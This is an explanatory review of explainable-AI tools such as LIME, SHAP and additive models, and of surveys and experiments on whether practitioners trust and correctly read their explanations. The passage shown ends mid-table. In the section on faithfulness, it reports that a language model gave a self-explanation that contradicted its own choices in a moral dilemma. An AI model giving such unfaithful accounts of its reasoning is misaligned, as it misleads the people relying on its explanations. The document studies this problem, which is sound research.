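# Do practitioners trust and understand AI explanations? Survey evidence on difficulties with XAI tools

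## What an AI explanation is and how the common tools produce one

Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of computer science that develops methods and software for showing people why an AI model produced a particular output. It exists because modern models learn from data instead of following rules that people wrote. To build a model that predicts whether borrowers will repay, for example, a developer feeds past loans to a training procedure, which adjusts thousands or even billions of internal numbers until the predictions fit the outcomes of those loans. The result may be a neural network or a collection of a thousand decision trees, and no one can tell from the numbers why it turned down a particular applicant.

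An *explanation method* is a procedure for describing a model's behaviour in a form people can read, usually a chart, a short list or a few sentences. A *tool* is software that implements a method. The *practitioners* who run these tools are developers, data scientists, machine-learning engineers and researchers who build, test or study models. Surveys ask them whether they trust and understand the explanations they get. Their answers are hard to assess without knowing what the tools compute, because the numbers on the charts often don't mean what a newcomer would guess.

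### Models people can read, and explanations added afterwards

Some models need no separate explanation. An *interpretable model* is simple enough in form that its own structure shows how it decides. One example is the generalized additive model, which goes back to the 1980s. Nori, Jenkins and colleagues (2019), in *InterpretML*, describe an open-source Microsoft package that includes a modern version. Applied to loans, its formula would begin like this:

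$$g(\hat{y}) = \beta_0 + f_{\text{age}}(\text{age}) + f_{\text{income}}(\text{income}) + \dots$$

Here $\hat{y}$ is the predicted outcome, $\beta_0$ is a starting value, and each $f$ is a curve for one input feature. The function $g$ relates the sum to the scale of the outcome, such as a probability. To make a prediction, the model looks up each of the applicant's features, such as age and income, on its own curve and adds up the results. Since each curve depends on only one feature, a developer can plot it and see that feature's whole effect. In one of Nori and colleagues' plots, the predicted probability climbs markedly between ages 20 and 50. Their version also allows a few terms that combine two features, and *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) points out that a developer can still draw these as heatmaps.

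On data that fits in a table, a model this readable can be as accurate as more opaque ones. On a census dataset of 32,561 people, the additive model scored 0.928 on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. With all models on default settings, a random forest scored 0.903 and XGBoost, a popular method that combines many decision trees, scored 0.922. Readable alternatives are harder to find for language models. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on the foundations of explainability research, prefer interpretable models where they are feasible but note that many modern models have no known interpretable form. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to verify. Their example is attention, a component of language models that some researchers took for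 a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it.

For a model that people cannot read, the alternative is a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate procedure computes after training. There are several kinds.

*Feature attribution* gives each input feature a number for its contribution to an output. It was the most common kind of explanation in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 70.6% of whom reported it.

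A *counterfactual explanation* describes a similar input that would have received a different output. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) give an imagined example in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*. A bank refuses a loan to a 32-year-old with a yearly income of 50,000 dollars and 4,000 dollars in the bank, and tells her to raise her balance to 14,000. She will probably assume that saving more than that won't hurt her chances, and that the advice will still hold when she is 34. The counterfactual guarantees neither, because a complicated model may switch back to refusal at a slightly higher balance or age.

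*Concept-based methods* look inside the model for representations of ideas that people can recognise, for example by training a small classifier to detect an idea from the model's internal activity. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present in that activity, but the model may not use it.

*Mechanistic interpretability* studies a model's internal computations and tests hypotheses about them by intervening, for instance by switching off one component and watching the output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this causal step to distinguish the approach from feature attribution, which identifies the inputs that matter but not how the model computes the output from them.

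*Text explanations* come from language models, which can write out in ordinary sentences why they gave an answer.

Researchers draw the boundaries between categories of explanation methods differently. Moshkovitz and colleagues class sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal activity into many separate features, as a concept-based method, while Barez and colleagues class them as a mechanistic one. Two surveys can therefore report different shares for a category even when the people surveyed use the same methods.

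### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the two best-known attribution methods. Its premise is that a complicated model may behave almost like a simple one near a single input. LIME is "model-agnostic", meaning that it works on any model, because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Suppose a classifier sorts newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism", and a developer wants to know why it labelled one post "atheism". LIME explains the label in four steps.

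1. It perturbs the input, making thousands of copies of the post with random words missing.
2. It queries the model with each copy and records the probability of "atheism".
3. It weights each copy by closeness to the original, so that a copy missing two words counts for more than one missing fifty.
4. It fits a simple linear model to the weighted results, using no more than a fixed number of words (ten, say). The coefficients of those words are the explanation.

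In symbols, the fitting step looks for a simple model $g$ that makes this sum small:

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\!\bigl(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2\bigr)$$

The original model is $f$, the original post is $x$, and each $z$ is a perturbed copy of $x$. The list $z'$ records which words are present or absent in $z$. $D$ measures the distance between $x$ and $z$, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance.

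Ribeiro and colleagues ran LIME on a newsgroup classifier that classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. The explanation exposed a fault that the accuracy score had hidden, because it gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no bearing on religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. On web pages about the same subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%.

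LIME's inventors named two of its weaknesses. If the model is highly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear model will describe it well there. And an explanation built from image patches cannot express a rule such as "sepia-toned pictures are retro", because the sepia covers the whole image. They considered LIME fairly robust to the randomness of the sampling, but *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) cites several studies in which repeated runs on the same input gave different results. It also cites a theoretical analysis in which changing one parameter reduced the coefficient of an important feature to zero. There is also no obviously right choice for the neighbourhood's width $\sigma$.

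### SHAP and a worked example

The other well-known method, SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule from game theory, the Shapley value of 1953, for dividing a payoff among players who earned it together. The features take the place of the players, and the payoff is the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output. In outline:

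1. Start from the base value, the output to expect when no feature is known.
2. Reveal the features one at a time in some order, and record how much each one moves the expected output.
3. Do the same for every possible order.
4. Average the changes for each feature. The average is its credit.

The formula for the credit $\phi_i$ of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

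$F$ is the set of all features and $S$ is a set of features already revealed. $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the features in $S$ are known, so the square bracket is the change from revealing $i$ next. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

A hypothetical loan model uses two features, debt and income. For one applicant, it predicts a default risk of 0.30 with neither feature known, 0.50 with only debt known, 0.20 with only income known and 0.60 with both known. The features can be added in two orders, debt first or income first.

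| Order of revealing | Change from debt | Change from income |
|---|---|---|
| Debt, then income | 0.50 − 0.30 = +0.20 | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 |
| Income, then debt | 0.60 − 0.20 = +0.40 | 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10 |
| Average (the credit) | +0.30 | 0 |

The credits add up to 0.30, which matches the rise in risk from 0.30 to 0.60. Income gets a credit of zero even though the model uses it. On its own, the applicant's income lowers the risk by 0.10, but once the debt is known, it raises the risk by 0.10, so the two effects cancel. Amoukou and Brunel call this a cancelling effect. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that even exactly computed Shapley values can give a relevant feature zero importance.

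A feature can also get zero credit because its value is average. Lundberg and Lee show that, for a linear model with independent features, a feature's credit equals its weight times the difference between its value and the average. An applicant with exactly average income therefore gets zero credit for income, however heavily the model weights it.

The opposite error, crediting a feature that played no part in the prediction, also occurs. Amoukou and Brunel construct a model that uses one pair of features when a switch variable is negative and a different pair when it is positive. When the switch is negative, the second pair doesn't affect the prediction, but it can still receive credit because some of the averaging is done with the switch unknown. In *Explainability is NOT a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) make a related argument from logic. They take a small decision tree with four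 yes-or-no features and an input for which three of the values guarantee the output whatever the fourth is. The fourth feature is therefore irrelevant to that prediction, and they argue that Shapley values can rank such a feature above a relevant one.

How much this matters depends on what a reader wants from the number. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of credits, only the Shapley rule meets three conditions. The credits must add up to the output, a missing feature must get nothing, and a feature's credit must not fall when the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more. None of these conditions implies that a feature with zero credit is unused. A Shapley value is the average change in the output when a feature is revealed, taken over the possible orders of revealing the features. Reading it as an answer to "does the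 model look at income?" is therefore a mistake, even when the value is correct. The mistake is easy to make. *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) found that few data scientists could accurately describe what the plots from such tools showed.

In the loan example, the software has to fill in the missing debt to calculate the expected risk when only income is known. It can average over the debts of people with a similar income, or over the debts of everybody in the dataset, which can produce combinations of income and debt that hardly ever occur. The two methods can give different values for "income only" and so different credits. The original SHAP paper used the first definition, while the most common packages use the second, according to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026). *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) accordingly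 treats Shapley values as a family of definitions, one for each choice of background data.

With 20 features there are more than a million subsets $S$, so most software estimates the credits from a sample. One such estimator, Kernel SHAP, is in effect LIME with a particular set of weights. It fits a linear model to patterns of present and absent features, and the weights make the coefficients come out as Shapley values. Because of the sampling, two runs can produce different explanations of the same output. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces this problem to the choice of subsets, the filling-in of missing features and the training of the model itself.

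### Faithfulness, plausibility and trust

*Faithfulness* is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually does. *Plausibility* is how reasonable the explanation looks to a person, even if it is unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg use a hypothetical system to show how much the two can differ. It highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. People who use it will make better decisions because they can recognize errors from the silly-looking explanations. But every explanation is unfaithful, because the highlighted text had nothing to do with the model's output.

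People therefore cannot judge faithfulness by eye. As Jacovi and Goldberg remark, if they already knew how the model worked, they would not need the explanation. Researchers have to test faithfulness instead, for example by deleting the supposedly important inputs and checking whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg also want faithfulness treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model must lose something. Faithfulness also depends on what the explanation is taken to claim. In the loan example, the zero for income accurately describes average changes but badly misrepresents which features the model uses.

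The gap between plausibility and faithfulness is most visible in text explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) calls them highly plausible and questionably faithful, because language models learn to produce fluent, agreeable prose that readers often find persuasive even when the answer is wrong. Even so, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) found that reading these explanations helped other models predict what a language model would answer in similar cases, although 5–15% of the explanations were highly misleading. In one case, GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, had to choose whether a car should drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it contradicted that principle by choosing to swerve when the sexes were swapped.

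*Trust* is an attitude, and researchers usually study it by asking people. *Reliance* is how a person acts on the system's output. A loan officer may say she distrusts a model but still follow every recommendation because she has no time to check. *Calibrated trust* is high when the system is right and low when it is wrong, so more trust is not always better.

An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues shows why. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They showed its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, first without explanations and then with them. Ten students trusted the model before seeing the explanations, and three did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations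 succeeded here by lowering trust. Calibration also requires explanations to keep trust high when a model deserves it, but the experiment could not test this because it included no sound model.

An item such as "Do explanations help you trust AI?" therefore runs together questions that can have different answers:

- Does the person trust the model? The students who saw the snow did not.
- Does the person trust the explanation, that is, believe that it is faithful? Those same students presumably did, or they would have had no reason to change their minds about the model.
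- Does the person understand the explanation? Someone can trust a SHAP chart completely and misread it.

A researcher can check the answer to only the last of these questions by asking the person about the chart. A data scientist who sees a zero for income and concludes that the loan model ignores income may answer yes to all three, but her third answer would be wrong.

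## What practitioners say about trusting explanations

When researchers ask practitioners about explanations and trust, practitioners usually talk about other people's trust. Developers say they need explanations to convince customers, managers and end users that a model is sound. They are more guarded about whether they themselves believe the explanations. The studies seldom ask separately about trust in the model and trust in the explanation.

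### Winning other people's trust

Habiba, Habib and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners from 11 companies, nine of them German, for *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (2024). Eight of the 14 were data scientists. Each interview lasted 35 to 55 minutes. The researchers asked the interviewees to define explainability in their own words.

Five of the practitioners defined explainability in terms of transparency and trust. A data manager said that it "contributes to establishing trust in new applications". A data scientist in the car industry focused on the model's input features, because features that nobody can trust or explain may cause problems in the model. Both were talking about trust in an AI system or its data, and neither asked whether an explanation might be wrong.

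Five interviewees also cited a trust gap with customers and end users, and ten cited the overlapping problem of communicating with non-technical people. Data scientists might use SHAP or LIME to explain a model to technical or legal colleagues, but they had no standard method for end users. Those who used such tools said that people unfamiliar with them may struggle to follow the results. One interviewee described the task as addressing each audience's concerns and building trust in the system's reliability.

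Nine of the 14 interviewees also mentioned some conflict between explanation and security or privacy. One, who had worked on detecting car insurance fraud, pointed out that a detailed account of why a claim looked fraudulent would help the next fraudster avoid detection.

Seven practitioners said that explainability often reduces accuracy. They may well have seen this trade-off in their own projects, but it isn't a general rule. In the census comparison by Nori and colleagues, the readable additive model scored slightly higher than XGBoost. Post-hoc explanations don't change a model's predictions, so explainability can only reduce accuracy when a team switches to a simpler model.

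Because the interviews were loosely structured, the counts show only how many people brought a subject up. Five mentions of a trust gap do not mean that the other nine interviewees saw none. Habiba and colleagues found their interviewees through personal contacts, LinkedIn and referrals, and showed them slides about XAI just before the interview. The interviews are good evidence that these concerns exist in industry, but weak evidence of how common they are.

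*The Thousand Faces of Explainable AI Along the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Decker, Gross and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 36 people, including managers, salespeople and safety engineers as well as data scientists, at the engineering company Siemens, startups, technical associations and research institutes. Companies selling AI said that customers now knew more about it and expected more, so explainability had become a way to stand out from competitors. Interviewees expected explainability to increase trust and acceptance, but they also said that trust depends on business habits, customer relations and the brand, and that even companies with trusted brands can meet mistrust when they start selling AI.

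The researchers all worked at Siemens, and they built the interviews around 11 hypotheses, all favourable to XAI or its importance. One was that XAI relieves a lack of trust in the models that data scientists develop. It is easy to get people to agree with a hypothesis like that, so the doubts that still came up deserve more weight.

### Using explanations without trusting them

Some of the clearest doubts come from people who know the methods well. In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 experts from Germany, Austria and Switzerland about AI and certification, in which an independent body confirms that a product meets a safety standard. Five of the experts were actively researching XAI. All 15 considered explainability important, which the researchers had expected because they had recruited people known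 to work on such topics.

The experts valued explanations for exposing biases and failures in a model, and for helping AI specialists talk to specialists in the model's subject area. They saw little potential in explaining models to lay users. They commonly used SHAP because it is free and easy to run, although they knew of the published criticisms and were sceptical of its reliability. One of Habiba and colleagues' interviewees similarly said that SHAP values may not give a full explanation or cover every unusual case.

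It makes sense to use a tool one distrusts for finding errors, because its explanations only have to indicate where to look. When LIME gave weight to the word "Posting" in the newsgroup classifier, a developer could count how often the word occurred in each class of the training data, and would have lost an hour if the explanation had been wrong.

Certification leaves less room for error because it depends on complete and correct information about the product, so Fresz and colleagues expect XAI to have a limited effect there. Similarly, Decker and colleagues' interviewees said XAI helps identify errors and support audits in safety work, but did not think it could establish on its own that a system is safe. End users are in a worse position than developers or certifiers because they have no training data to inspect and usually cannot run a second method.

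Mozilla's *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023) also found "little confidence" among builders in the effectiveness of XAI tools. It drew on 52 survey respondents and seven interviewees. The respondents all worked on AI transparency in their organisations, so unfamiliarity with the subject probably doesn't explain their doubts. Their main concern in their own work was accuracy and debugging, ahead of helping people affected by a system understand its decisions.

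"Effectiveness" is a broad term, however. A tool may be ineffective because its explanations are unfaithful, which is a reason to distrust them, or because customers can't understand explanations that are faithful, which is a reason to redesign the charts. Later questions also have fewer responses, since only 19 people completed all 48.

Understanding an AI system well can give a developer good reason to trust it less. Of 24 respondents, 92% said they understood which metric their AI system was optimised for. Of the 25 who answered the next question, only 68% thought that the metric matched the system's stated goal. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky give the example of a system optimised for ad clicks, on the assumption that people click on what they find useful, that ends up promoting clickbait.

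### What financial firms told their regulators

If practitioners use SHAP while doubting it, figures on how many organisations use explanation methods are weak evidence of trust. The best-known figures come from the Bank of England, the UK's central bank, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial companies. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports the two bodies' third survey, which 118 firms answered.

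Among firms already using AI, 81% used some explanation method. Feature importance, a general ranking of the inputs, was the most popular at 72%, followed by Shapley values at 64%. Over half the firms used three or more methods. Yet when the regulators asked firms how well they understood the AI technologies they used, 46% reported only "partial understanding" and 34% "complete understanding".

The two sets of percentages have different bases. The 81% is a share of the roughly 89 firms that used AI, so about 72 firms used an explanation method. The 34% is a share of the roughly 100 firms that used AI or planned to within three years, so about 34 firms claimed complete understanding. Even if all 34 used an explanation method, about 38 others used one without claiming complete understanding.

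The 46% of firms that reported partial understanding attributed it largely to models from outside suppliers, which accounted for a third of AI uses. A bank can run SHAP on a credit model its own staff built and still know very little about a chatbot it bought, so the figure doesn't show that explanations failed. The survey also asked for each firm's answers about its AI and didn't measure whether individual data scientists found a chart clear or believed it. Respondents were answering a regulator, which gave them a reason to overstate their firm's understanding, so admissions of partial understanding are more credible than claims of complete understanding.

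The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) is the fourth survey in its series. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), a news report on the results, 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full questionnaire. Suppliers' products made up 39% of the AI systems firms reported, up from 33% in 2024, and 53% of those they classed as highly material, up from 35%. Limited transparency constrained adoption of external AI systems for 34% of respondents. The regulators caution that differences in respondents and scope limit comparisons with earlier years. Still, if outside suppliers were the main reason firms only partly understood their AI systems in 2024, that reason has probably become more important.

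### Asking people whether explanations raise their trust

A more direct approach is to ask people whether explanations make them trust AI. In *HOW CAN EXPLAINABLE AI IMPROVE TRUST AND TRANSPARENCY IN MEDICAL DIAGNOSIS SYSTEMS*, Seitenov, Bekbussinova and colleagues (2026) asked 30 medical students, 13 of whom had no experience with AI. The students rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and "I trust AI more with explanations" averaged 4.47. These students are future users of diagnostic systems rather than builders, but a statement worded like this has the same problems whoever rates it.

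Nearly all the statements on the list were favourable to explainable AI, and some people tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. The students also rated the idea of explanations without comparing a diagnosis that had one with a diagnosis that didn't, so the 4.47 reflects how they expect explanations to affect them. This is decent evidence that these 30 students welcome explanations, but it cannot show that explanations would raise their trust in a real system, let alone that the trust would be deserved.

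The wording also implies that more trust is better, but the students in Ribeiro and colleagues' wolf and husky experiment were right to lose trust in the classifier after seeing the explanations. Their loss of trust would count as a failure in a survey that measures success by agreement with "I trust AI more with explanations".

Seitenov and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.48 between knowledge of XAI and trust in AI-supported decisions, and concluded that understanding directly affects trust. But the students rated their own knowledge of XAI, and nobody tested them. Students who are enthusiastic about AI, or who tend to choose high ratings, will rate both their understanding and their trust highly, which alone produces a correlation. Trusting AI could also lead people to feel that they understand it.

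A correlation of 0.48 means that one rating accounts for about 23% of the variation in the other (0.48² ≈ 0.23), but this estimate is also imprecise. With 30 people, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.72, so the relationship could be weak or strong. That interval assumes a random sample, whereas the study recruited these students through convenience and snowball sampling.

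Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. Seitenov and colleagues report that 24 of the 30 students gave the top rating to the statement that explanations help them understand, and that nobody rated it below 3. That would make the average at least 4.6, but they report 4.07. The figures for the trust statement don't have this problem, but the survey is still weak evidence because it is small and loosely reported.

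### Distrust where there is no explanation

Complaints about missing explanations are more concrete, because practitioners can describe what they had to do instead. In *Explainability as a Compliance Requirement*, Shah, Hussein and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten requirements engineers, who set out what a system must do and check that its design complies. The engineers worked in regulated or safety-critical fields such as aerospace, cars and medical devices. They complained that AI products that turn written requirements into design diagrams, which are not XAI tools, gave no reasons for the diagrams.

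Nine of the ten engineers described the outputs as opaque. In one case, the requirements clearly stated that the system should pause, but the tool left the pause out of its diagram without explanation. In another, a diagram for a vehicle lacked interactions between the brakes and the central controller. Engineers in every field represented had to check the diagrams by hand against the original text, and some spent weeks on it, which delayed their projects. One team didn't show the diagrams to outside stakeholders "because we can't explain them properly". Three engineers had stopped using such tools.

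These accounts are stronger evidence than a rating of 4.47 because they describe things that happened at work, but they leave the cause uncertain. An engineer would distrust a tool that left part of a braking system out of a diagram, even if it fluently explained every box and arrow. Shah and colleagues asked what difficulties arose "due to the lack of explainability", which steers answers towards that cause. Better explanations might well shorten the checking. The engineers wanted the tools to trace each element of a diagram to its source in the requirements, which would have made the missing pause easier to find. But a team that has to meet ISO 26262, the safety standard for vehicle electronics, would still have to check the design.

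### Trust from explanations or from experience

One of the engineers also said that the team had become more sceptical over time and had come to treat the output as "a rough starting point". This fits the idea that people trust a system according to how often they have seen it be right, and that explanations play a small part. The remarks about brands and customer relations that Decker and colleagues heard fit it too, because a reputation is largely other people's experience. If this is right, a company that wants its customers to trust a model would do better to show them its error rate on cases like theirs than to send them SHAP charts. An AI safety expert interviewed by Habiba and colleagues similarly thought that the inner workings of a system could overwhelm users, and proposed giving them measures of performance and robustness that they could understand.

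People can learn from experience whether to trust a system only if they find out whether it was right. A loan officer learns which approved borrowers fail to repay, but not which rejected applicants would have repaid. A system can also perform well for the wrong reasons. Someone who had used the newsgroup classifier only on newsgroup posts would have come to trust it, and would have been surprised by its poor results on web pages. Rare failures may not show up in experience either, and in safety-critical work it is unacceptable to wait for them to happen.

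A more basic objection is that people also want explanations for reasons other than trust. Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky argue that the information that helps someone improve a system differs from the information that establishes who is accountable for it. Developers need to find faults, and often want an explanation because they already distrust the model. Auditors and regulators need comprehensive information to verify that a company has followed the rules, even if the company has a good record. End users may want to object to a decision, opt out, or find out who is responsible for it. For example, someone who has been refused a loan can use an explanation to contest the refusal even if she never trusts the model.

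## What practitioners understand: self-ratings compared with tests

Few studies have both asked practitioners how well they understand explanations and tested them with questions that have known answers. The first was a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues, and later researchers reused its dataset and questions. It covered two tools, InterpretML's readable generalized additive model and the post-hoc SHAP package. Some of Kaur's team had helped build InterpretML.

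### Faults in a census dataset

Kaur and colleagues first interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about problems in their daily work and listed six issues. They then built an exercise around the list and watched 11 data scientists work through it. Each participant received 1994 US census data, a model that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, a printed tutorial and one of the two tools, chosen at random. Six used the additive model and five used SHAP.

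One of the issues was missing data, which people often fill in with the average value. To imitate a bad case of this, the researchers changed the age to 38, the average in the dataset, for 10% of the people who earned more than 50,000 dollars and for nobody who earned less. This created a surplus of well-paid 38-year-olds, so the model learned that being 38 predicts a high income, and its predictions jumped at that age. A chart that showed the jump was faithful to the model, but a careful reader should still have suspected the data, because no ordinary cause would raise people's incomes at 38 and lower them again at 39.

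| Issue | What participants had to notice | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| Missing values | Predictions spike at age 38 | 4 of 11 |
| Duplicate categories | "Federal Employee", "Federal Worker" and "Federal Govt." mean the same | 1 of 11 |
| Arbitrary categories | Weekly working hours come in wide bands, such as 30–60 | 3 of 11 |
| Redundant features | Two features both record education | 3 of 11 |
| Changes over time | A model trained on 1994 data may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
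| Difficulty of debugging | 20 misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |

Participants got credit for an issue even if they only expressed confusion or suspicion about it or asked for more tests, but on average they identified just 2.5 of the six. The two issues that most people caught required general caution more than close reading of a chart. The researchers had created three of the others by altering the data on ages, federal job titles and bands of hours, and participants caught those in 8 of 33 chances (24%).

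On average, participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7, and their confidence that the explanations were reasonable at 5.0.

The self-rating of 5.6 out of 7 and the test score of 2.5 out of 6 measure different things. The rating was about the charts, while the test was mostly about the dataset and the model. A participant could read a chart correctly and still miss the fault in the data behind it. One participant noticed that age 38 had the strongest positive influence on income and didn't know why, but concluded that "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". Another ran a statistical test, found that it agreed with SHAP about age, and gave the highest possible confidence ratings. But the statistical test used the same altered data, so its agreement with SHAP was not evidence that the ages were correct.

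### Misuse and disuse

Kaur and colleagues call this kind of over-reliance *misuse*, a term from earlier research on automation, and found it in most of the 11 participants. Some trusted the tools because other people used them. One said that SHAP, as a publicly available tool, "must be doing something right". Another said they didn't fully understand SHAP values, but reasoned that the tool was popular and must be displaying them for a reason.

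Two participants showed the opposite pattern, *disuse*, giving up on a tool that could have helped. One complained that the additive model's charts came with no interpretation. The other could not understand how SHAP calculated its numbers, said the display made them easy to misinterpret, and wanted to go back and check every answer.

The participant who distrusted the SHAP display had a good point, because a newcomer is unlikely to guess from a coloured bar how SHAP averages each feature's contributions to a prediction. A data scientist who stops using a chart for this reason may understand it better than a colleague who finds it perfectly clear.

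### Charts with the wrong labels

Kaur and colleagues followed the exercise with an online survey because eleven people at one company are too few to support percentages. They recruited through company mailing lists and social media, removed gibberish, and kept 197 responses from people with some experience of machine learning. The survey used the same dataset, models and tools as the exercise.

Each participant saw one tool, with either normal or manipulated charts, which made four groups of 46 to 51 people. In the manipulated charts, the researchers had rearranged the feature names so that the features with the smallest contributions appeared most important, and vice versa. Everyone answered four multiple-choice questions with known answers, such as which feature was the third most important according to the explanation.

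Participants who saw the additive model answered more of these questions correctly than those who saw SHAP. They were also more confident in their understanding and found the task less demanding. This held for both normal and manipulated charts, which suggests that the additive model's charts are easier to understand. But the packages draw their charts differently, so the advantage may come partly from their design.

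Rearranging the names did not change the scores or people's confidence in their understanding. The questions were about what the chart displayed, and a person can read a false chart correctly, so this result is less alarming than it sounds. Participants who saw manipulated charts also noticed that something was wrong and were less confident that the model was reasonable, especially if they had the additive model.

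However, the participants wrongly blamed the model. It was the same in both versions, and only the labels on the explanation were false, yet participants' confidence that the explanation was reasonable didn't fall. The students in the wolf and husky experiment were right to blame the model, but someone who sees a single odd chart can't tell whether the model is bad or the explanation is wrong.

The clearest evidence of poor understanding comes from a simpler task, in which participants described in their own words what the score axis, which appeared on all the charts, represented. The axis was labelled "Score" for the additive model and "Shap value" for SHAP. Three of the researchers sorted the answers until they agreed on every one.

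| Type of chart | Accurate | Partly accurate | Repeated the axis title | Did not understand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction | 5.6% | 16.4% | 23.4% | 54.6% |
| One feature across its values | 1.9% | 7.5% | 43.0% | 47.6% |
| The whole model | 1.9% | 1.9% | 48.2% | 48.0% |

Participants who repeated the axis title may have known more than they wrote, since the survey took about 44 minutes and typing "SHAP value" is a quick way to get past a question. Haste is a less likely explanation for the answers in the last column, where people often thought that the scores were the model's predictions or the labels in the data. In the loan example, this would mean reading the score of +0.30 for debt as a 30% risk of default, when the model predicted a 60% risk for that applicant.

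### Willingness to deploy the model

The survey also asked whether the model was ready for use. About two thirds of participants thought it was, 14.2% were neutral, and 18.3% gave it a low rating. Participants who saw manipulated charts had less confidence in the model but were no less willing to deploy it.

Many participants relied on intuition. One thought the performance figures looked good and would "deploy it and see if it works". Some said they would persuade a customer by asking the customer to trust their judgement. Others made up stories that fitted the charts. One approved of the model for predicting higher incomes for widowed people, "since they are more likely to inherit assets". Another was shown a manipulated chart, described a married, college-educated person in full-time private-sector work, and concluded that the prediction made sense.

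The more cautious participants used the charts to raise questions. One asked, "What the heck is happening with the 37/38 year olds?" Another wanted to see confidence intervals and an overall test score first. Because the question was hypothetical, these ratings probably overstate what people would do at work, where a bad model can lose them customers. The reasons participants gave are more informative, because they show people taking reassurance from a chart that should have prompted further checks.

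In this survey, participants' confidence in their understanding had a correlation of 0.49 with their scores on the multiple-choice questions. A manager could therefore use such self-ratings to guess which of two colleagues reads the charts better, but not to judge whether either reads them well enough.

### Looking for faults with LIME and SHAP

*Explainability for Embedding AI* (Weber, 2025) reports three online surveys from Munich. The first found that people want explanations. Participants rated their interest in explanations for nine applications that use AI, such as navigation and personalised medicine, and later for five that don't use it for their core functions, such as email. People with a computer science background wanted fewer explanations than others did for those five, but about as many for the nine that use AI.

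In the next survey, 17 people read a short introduction to LIME and SHAP with worked examples. Three were data scientists, five were software engineers or architects, one was a researcher, and the rest were computer science students. About as many found the methods helpful as saw no immediate benefit, and two thirds saw no benefit for calibrating their trust. The survey ended with multiple-choice questions about what conclusions the explanations supported, but Weber gives no scores for them, so only the self-reports are available.

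The last survey tested whether people could use the methods to find faults. Its 21 participants were 14 computer science students, three software developers, two data scientists and two academic researchers. They worked with data on Californian house prices, once in its original form and once with two faults. Weber had changed the median income in a quarter of the records with house values above 200,000, and had swapped the labels of longitude and the number of households. The swap produced odd explanations in which latitude had a lot of weight and longitude hardly any, even though house prices depend on location and a model therefore needs both coordinates.

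Participants rated their understanding of the model highly, found the explanations plausible and had confidence in the model. Two people using SHAP found one of the faults, and one person using LIME found a fault. Weber had asked them directly whether they could detect any anomalies or errors, so they had more warning than the data scientists who overlooked the spike at age 38.

At most three of the 21 participants (14%) found any faults. With such a small sample, the true rate among similar people could be anywhere from about 3% to 36%. That is still low for faults this large, but most participants were students, so the result is weak evidence about experienced data scientists, who made up a tenth of the sample.

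Weber also objects that LIME and SHAP provide a general understanding of a model and were not designed for debugging. A developer looking for swapped labels would normally inspect the data. But LIME's inventors promoted it partly with examples of finding faults, and practitioners use such tools for debugging, so it is fair to test them on this. A more serious problem is that everyone in these tests had an explanation tool, so the results don't show whether the tools helped. People without one might have found even fewer faults.

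### Scores with and without the tools

Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) did include such a comparison in their experiment, *Interpretability Gone Bad*. They registered their hypotheses in advance and randomly assigned 119 practitioners to five groups. All the groups worked with the same income data, including the false 38-year-olds, and answered five multiple-choice questions about the data and the model, such as why the model had misclassified someone.

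| Group | Correct answers | Time on the questions |
|---|---|---|
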